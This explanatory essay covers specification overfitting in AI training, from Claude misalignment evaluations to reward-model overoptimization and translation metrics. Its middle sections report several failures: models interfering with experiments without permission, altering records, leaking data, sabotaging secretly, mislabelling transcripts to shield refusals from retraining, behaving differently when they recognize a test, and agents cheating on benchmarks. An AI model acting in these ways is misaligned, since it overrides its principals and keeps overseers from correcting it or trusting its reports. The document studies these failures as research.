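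When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize. Both versions are equally direct, which suggests that direct training against misaligned behaviour may fail to transfer because the target is narrow, and that adding different measures of the same requirement can help. Anthropic's honeypot data came from a single type of scenario, so the weak transfer in *Teaching Claude Why* may be due as much to the narrowness of the data as to the directness of the training.

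The checks for damage were less thorough. A method failed only if its results on mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following fell by more than chance could easily explain, so a method that caused small losses could pass. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that other abilities may have suffered. They also warn that fixing one failure can worsen another, but in the main experiments the agents fixed only one at a time.

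In a later experiment, an agent addressed all ten failures together in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, rejecting any method that made one of them significantly worse. With about 2,400 training examples, the model scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full safety training. However, the agent had been optimizing for that audit, so the score is not a held-out result and probably overstates how well the method works.

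The researchers confirmed that agents tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 methods. In most of these, the agent reran an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but in ten it built training data that copied a benchmark's format. None of those ten ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted.

### New scenarios after a perfect score

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the agentic misalignment tests, and that the company has used its principle-based methods on every model since. Kutasov and colleagues caution that the figure holds only for their current tests. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to check whether the result extends further by putting Opus 4.5 and several later models into new simulated jobs. The team includes researchers from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute.

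In one scenario, an AI company is about to run an experiment after its managers overruled the model's objection. In another, the founder of a failed company wants help hiding from his investors a $35,000 payment to himself. In a third, an AI company publishes a misleading safety result and dismisses the model's warnings. Each model went through each scenario 20 times.

| Model | Interfered with the experiment without permission | Altered records to hide the payment | Sent confidential information outside |
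|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 8 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Opus 4.6 | 13 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Opus 4.7 | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The Claude models always told the team when they had interfered with the experiment, whereas Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly in 11 of its 20 runs. The Claude models' good record on covert sabotage therefore held up in a new setting. Their good record on acting without permission did not, which shows that a perfect score on the honeypots did not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere.

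These counts give only rough estimates, since even 0 in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%. The rates also don't indicate how often models fail in these ways in ordinary use, because Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would make models fail and developed some of those scenarios using Opus 4.5.

The study can't measure how much of Anthropic's improvement carried over, because it did not include Sonnet 4 or any other model from before the new training. It also did not include Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, the two models trained on honeypots, so it can't compare evaluation-like training with principle-based training.

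Failure rates were much higher in a further experiment, in which Lynch and colleagues asked models to label 18 transcripts according to whether an AI had followed its operator's instructions. In every transcript the AI had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". The researchers told the models that transcripts with this label would be used to train future models not to behave that way. Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, did so 86% of the time. When they told Opus 4.8 instead that the wrong label would discourage refusals, its error rate dropped to 3%.

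In their reasoning, the models often wrote that the AI had refused, but that an honest label would do harm. It is unclear whether principle-based training caused this, because there is no version of the same model without that training to compare with. A model that has learned why certain behaviour is right might break its instructions to protect that behaviour, which would be a form of specification overfitting specific to teaching principles. Models from other developers gave the wrong label in only 1% to 14% of cases, but the team had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models are especially likely to defend.

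Clearer instructions with a stricter definition of "non-compliant" greatly reduced the Claude models' error rates, to between 7% and 23%. With these instructions, several of the models often declined to give a label, which Anthropic's constitution permits.

The result also matters for measurement, because developers increasingly use language models to grade other language models. In a small test, Lynch and colleagues had Opus 4.6 run a Petri audit and label the outcome, again warning it that the label would be used to train away refusals. It gave the wrong label in all ten runs. This is a reason to have people check a sample of audit labels, especially when the grading model and the model under test come from the same developer. It doesn't justify discarding the results of ordinary audits, which don't usually include such a warning.

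### Models that recognize the test

A model may also behave well because it can tell that it is being tested. The experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* started from models whose initial training ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so those models could not have read about it. But a model trained on thousands of honeypots could still learn to recognise them, and then behave well in honeypots without behaving any better elsewhere.

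Some evidence suggests that recognizing a test affects the scores. Lynch and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers suppressed the activity inside Sonnet 4.5 that represents being under evaluation. Its blackmail rate on the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. Sonnet 4.5 is one of the two models that Anthropic trained on honeypots, and we would expect this rise if that training had partly taught it to spot the test. But Lynch and colleagues give no equivalent figure for a model trained on advice, and a model can learn to recognize tests in other ways.

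Reading a model's reasoning isn't enough to tell whether recognizing a test affected its behaviour. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in an evaluation in 12 of its 20 runs of the experiment scenario. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. Recognizing a test evidently doesn't always make a model behave better, and a model can recognize one without mentioning it. In their work on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any training method that increased a model's awareness of being evaluated. Developers could apply the same rule to honeypots and advice if they can detect awareness that the model doesn't put into words.

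## Directness or optimization pressure: what drives overfitting?

Direct methods may overfit more only because they apply more optimization pressure, meaning that training or selection pushes the system further towards a higher score. On this view, the value of a high score depends on this pressure and on how well the metric tracks the requirement, and directness matters only through these two factors. If so, a short round of training on swapped names could cause less overfitting than a general method whose settings the developers had tuned for months against the name-swap test.

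### How measures fail under pressure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimizing a metric can break the relationship between the metric and the goal. Two of them require only selection. In regressional failure, the metric equals the goal plus some error, so selecting the highest scores also selects for errors that raise the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. In extremal failure, a relationship that held for ordinary scores breaks down at extreme ones. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it can measure, so readings near the top of its scale no longer predict wind damage.

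Causal failure happens when an intervention breaks the link between a measure and its goal. For example, a teacher can raise grades by altering them, without anyone learning more. Adversarial failure involves another agent with goals of its own, as in the (possibly untrue) story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

Causal failure is the best argument that directness matters in its own right. A classifier that memorizes 500 test pairs raises its score without better meeting the requirement, much as the teacher did. An indirect method has to work through some other property of the system, so it usually can't raise the score this way.

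Indirect methods can also fail causally, though, by intervening on something that lies between the goal and the metric, as Manheim and Garrabrant describe. The image defences that hid their gradients are arguably an example, since they changed what an attack relies on without fixing the weakness itself.

### When the error is only noise

The simplest case is a score that equals true quality plus independent noise, where both follow normal distributions. If a system scores above average, the share of its lead that is real is, on average,

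real share = Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and show that it also holds approximately when the noise is small and bounded.

Suppose a company picks the highest-scoring of 100 review classifiers, whose true pass rates on name swaps have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Winner's lead in score | Real lead | Real share |
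|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 2.8 points | 2.2 points | 80% |
| 1 point | 3.5 points | 1.8 points | 50% |
| 2 points | 5.6 points | 1.1 points | 20% |
| 3 points | 7.9 points | 0.8 points | 10% |

As the noise grows, the winner's score rises but its true pass rate falls. With 500 test pairs, the noise in the name-swap score was about 1.2 points. If true pass rates also varied by 1.2 points, half of the winner's lead would be real. In the earlier example of 300 equally good classifiers, true pass rates didn't vary, so none of the lead was real.

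Extra optimization pressure doesn't change the share of the lead that is real. With a noise of 1 point, the best of ten classifiers leads by 2.2 points, of which 1.1 are real, and the best of 1,000 leads by 4.6, of which 2.3 are real. With noise of this kind, the score overstates true quality by more points as pressure increases, but true quality keeps rising. Directness doesn't appear in the formula either, so it could matter only by changing one of the two variances.

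In practice, errors are often related to quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, extend the calculation to this case. If c is the covariance between quality and error, the share becomes

(Var(quality) + c) / (Var(quality) + Var(error) + 2c)

The assumption that quality varies more than the error keeps quality's share of any gain in score positive. Without that assumption, the share can be negative. For example, if quality has variance 1, the error has variance 4, and their covariance is −1.5, the share is −0.25, so each extra point of score lowers quality by a quarter of a point on average. In that case, the metric was negatively correlated with quality before any optimization. With normal distributions, optimization either keeps improving quality or reduces it from the first step, so a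 metric that helps at first and harms later needs another explanation.

Rare but very large grading errors can cause overfitting. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 triggers a flaw in an automatic grader and gets top marks although it is worthless. A developer who picks the best-scoring of ten answers triggers the flaw about 1% of the time. The chance rises to about 10% with 100 answers, 63% with 1,000, and almost 100% with 10,000. It rises because the developer is selecting from more answers, while the grader's accuracy stays the same.

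Theoretical results are similar. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur. If large errors and exceptional quality are both rare enough, quality keeps rising even though the score can no longer rank the top candidates, a result Majka and El-Mhamdi call benign. If large errors are much more common than exceptional quality, and unrelated to it, further optimization becomes useless. In one example where error and quality are related, optimization drives quality to its minimum, and quality falls faster when extreme errors are less common. The tail alone therefore doesn't determine how bad the damage will be.

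### A stand-in for human judgement

Developers often train language models on human preferences. People say which of two answers they prefer, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers optimize the language model for the reward model's score. To find out how much they can safely optimize, they would need a large number of new human judgements.

Gao and colleagues avoided that cost by using a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the score the gold model gave its answers.

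They used best-of-n selection, with the proxy as the scorer, and reinforcement learning, with the proxy's score as the reward. For both, the team measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

Here y is an answer from the optimized system, π(y) is the probability that this system gives it, and π₀(y) is the probability under the original model. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score R:

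best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β differ between methods and between proxies. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimization lowers it. Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to extremal failure, and the gap between α and the slope of the proxy score to noise.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, with a height of α²/4β. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the peak is at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. The gold score there is 1.25, measured in standard deviations of the gold score. Most of the benefit comes early, since choosing from 100 answers already gives 1.18. Past the peak, extra computation makes the chosen answer worse, and the score falls to 1.16 at 60,000 answers.

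The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. The curves describe averages, and results for single questions can be less regular. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the system selected "A sponge" from ten answers. From 100, it selected an answer about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a much lower gold score. From 30,000, it selected a pothole, which had a slightly higher gold score than the sponge.

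Best-of-n doesn't change the language model, so over-optimization doesn't require training. Both methods target the proxy's score itself, so directness was held constant, but the result ranged from a clear improvement to a decline, depending on the pressure and the proxy. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. This strongly supports the view that pressure and the quality of the measure matter. It can't show that directness doesn't matter, because the study included no indirect method.

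Whether the decline counts as specification overfitting depends on the baseline. Optimizing past the peak raises the proxy score and lowers the gold score, which meets the definition if the peak is the baseline. Relative to the original model, the gold score in the illustration stays positive until d = 5, and reaching that point would take about 200 billion answers per question.

Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL divergence to compare optimization pressure across methods, because reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model than best-of-n did for the same improvement. The two methods looked much more similar when they plotted the gold score against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak.

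### Training without a reward model

If the learned score is the problem, developers might avoid it by training on the human comparisons themselves. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this with the loss

loss = −log σ( b × [ log( π(y₁)/π₀(y₁) ) − log( π(y₂)/π₀(y₂) ) ] )

where people preferred answer y₁ to answer y₂, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. A smaller b lets the model move further from the original.

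In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of b, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human-written ones. All three methods produced a similar hump-shaped curve, with models winning more comparisons at first as they moved further from the original, and then fewer. Models with the loosest limits often did best after training on only a quarter of the data. The reinforcement learning curve from Gao and colleagues fitted these results well.

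So the problem remains even without a separate reward model. It also remained after correcting for length, although writing longer answers is a well-known way for such models to win comparisons without writing better ones. The decline was smaller with IPO, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or none.

Larger models were less prone to over-optimization here, whereas Gao and colleagues found that language model size made almost no difference. One possible reason is that in DPO the language model also serves as the reward model, and larger reward models did help in the earlier study. GPT-4's judgements are also only a proxy for human judgement, so some of the hump could reflect GPT-4's preferences.

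### How much pressure a measure can bear

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how the safe amount of pressure depends on the data behind the proxy. In a simplified model, they prove that

gain ≤ s × √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here s is the standard deviation of true quality among answers, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If p is 1% and there are 600 comparisons, the second term is about 2.6, and choosing from more than about 34 answers can't raise the limit further. With 300,000 comparisons, the limit stops rising at about 16,000 answers.

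They tested the effect of the amount of data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, using the proxies to choose from up to 8,192 answers. As predicted, the best gold score grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises this square root by only 40%, so developers gain little from a great deal of extra data. For the smallest proxy, a curve in log M fitted about as well. They also imitated reinforcement learning by reweighting existing answers, rather than training a language model against the proxies.

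A reward model that scores every answer five points too high is inaccurate, but it ranks answers perfectly, so no amount of selection by its scores does harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses an offset like this to show that optimizing an imperfect proxy need not make true quality rise and then fall. Depending on the proxy's errors, true quality can also rise throughout, fall immediately, or fall and then recover.

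Quality can fall almost as soon as training begins. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions dropped from 50% to 33% accuracy on 84 held-out questions between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, while its proxy reward rose. The KL divergence was still only about 0.007. By the end of the run, accuracy on a larger set had fallen by 43 percentage points, and the answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. Light optimization pressure was enough to reduce accuracy because the proxy had almost no correlation with it during training.

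Good results on a fixed test don't guarantee that a proxy will stay reliable under optimization. *CriticHack* (2026) studies reward models that judge robots from images, and reports one whose weakness was masked in exactly the cases that optimization makes more common. This is a problem for any plan to check a metric first and then optimize it freely.

Better selection rules can reduce overfitting. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that best-of-n accuracy on the mathematics problems in GSM8K rose and then fell as n grew, but kept rising when the selection rule penalized answers unlike the reward model's usual inputs. Updating the reward model with new human judgements also helps, though *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that each round helps less. Gao and colleagues had estimated the benefit of k rounds as β × d × log k, so going from four rounds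 to eight adds no more than going from one to two.

### One metric to improve and to judge translations

Machine translation offers a comparison between two ways of using a metric. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when developers use a metric to improve a translation system and then evaluate it with the same metric or a similar one.

One experiment trained a small language model on 80,000 translated examples from a pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or by one of three metrics. Each metric gave the highest scores to systems trained on data chosen by that metric or a closely related one. But choosing data this way also had a fairly clear real benefit. For English to Chinese, data chosen by the metric CometKiwi gave better results than random data on all nine evaluation metrics.

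In the other experiment, a larger system wrote 20 candidate translations of each text, and a metric picked the one that agreed best with the others. COMET and BLEURT are neural networks trained to predict human ratings, while chrF and BLEU count overlaps with a reference translation.

| How the system chose its translation (English to Chinese) | COMET | BLEURT | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
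| Ordinary decoding, no metric | 87.2 | 72.9 | 43.2 | 44.5 |
| COMET picks from 20 | 88.4 | 72.6 | 39.8 | 40.2 |
| BLEURT picks from 20 | 87.1 | 74.3 | 38.9 | 39.1 |

The chosen metric rose while all the others in the table fell, which meets the definition of specification overfitting. The lower overlap scores may exaggerate the damage, because a good translation can use different words from the reference. People in earlier studies also preferred translations chosen by metrics to those from ordinary decoding. Still, a system that chose its output with COMET came first in every language pair of a 2024 competition on automatic metrics, but not in the human evaluation.

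Using the metric to pick data thus seems to distort scores less than using it to pick outputs. Directness could explain this, since picking outputs is closer to the metric, but optimization pressure could explain it equally well, since picking outputs applies the metric to every sentence the system is judged on. The experiments also started from different systems, and the weaker one had more room for real improvement.

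Pombal and colleagues also found a limit to held-out specifications. Selecting with BLEURT inflated COMET scores relative to chrF, probably because the two neural metrics share similar training data and designs. Among the strongest systems, three other neural metrics matched human rankings slightly less well than COMET did, even though one system had used COMET to select its output. Switching to a related metric may therefore not help. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) used a safer method, selecting with one metric, evaluating with several of different kinds, and having people judge the English–Japanese translations.

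### Weighing the two explanations

Experiments with a gold model show that optimization pressure contributes to overfitting. The work on overtuning suggests that indirect methods can overfit too, if developers try hundreds of versions and keep the one that scores best. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, for a theoretical agent, that limited pressure on some imperfect proxy can improve on the present situation even where unlimited pressure would be catastrophic. A direct method may be quite safe if it stops early.

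In practice, however, more direct methods usually also apply more optimization pressure. A developer who picks the best of ten settings for an indirect method evaluates the metric ten times, while one who trains on the metric uses it at every step. Choosing an indirect method is therefore a crude way to limit pressure, which is useful when nobody knows how much pressure would cause overfitting.

There is also some evidence that directness matters apart from optimization pressure. If the score is the best measure of pressure, as Gao and colleagues suggest, then two methods with equal scores have applied similar pressure. Patch Gaussian and AugMix had equal scores, but Patch Gaussian, the more direct method, kept less of its gain. AugMix's greater breadth may explain the difference.

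### An experiment to separate them

With the restaurant review classifier, researchers could separate the explanations by varying directness at equal pressure:

1. Before optimizing anything, train several dozen ordinary classifiers and measure how closely the name-swap score tracks the held-out specifications.
2. Prepare three training sets of equal size and quality: reviews with the test's twenty names swapped, reviews with cities or dishes swapped, and a wider range of ordinary reviews.
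3. Train the same starting model on each set, several times over, and save copies at short intervals.
4. From each run, take the copies that first reach 93%, 94% and 95% on one half of the name-swap pairs. Check their scores on the other half, because picking a copy by its score is also selection.
5. Compare copies with equal scores on new names, on changes that should alter the verdict, and on accuracy for negative reviews.

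Among copies with equal scores, directness has an effect of its own here if those trained on the twenty names do worse on the held-out specifications, and no effect if all the copies do equally well. The test with new names would need to be large. At a pass rate of 95%, the standard error of the difference between two classifiers is about 1.4 points with 500 separate pairs each, and about 0.4 points with 5,000.

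The first step makes it possible to refute the pressure explanation. Training on the twenty names did weaken the link between the metric and the requirement, so someone could always defend that explanation by blaming the quality of the measure. But if the link was equally good for all three methods before training, directness is what weakened it.

The general reviews may never raise the score to 95%. The researchers could then compare all three methods only at lower scores, where even the direct methods have had little chance to overfit. They should therefore also run a second version that gives every method the same amount of training and lets the scores differ. If the direct methods did worse only in the second version, the harm would come from optimization pressure, and stopping their training earlier might work as well as replacing them with indirect methods.
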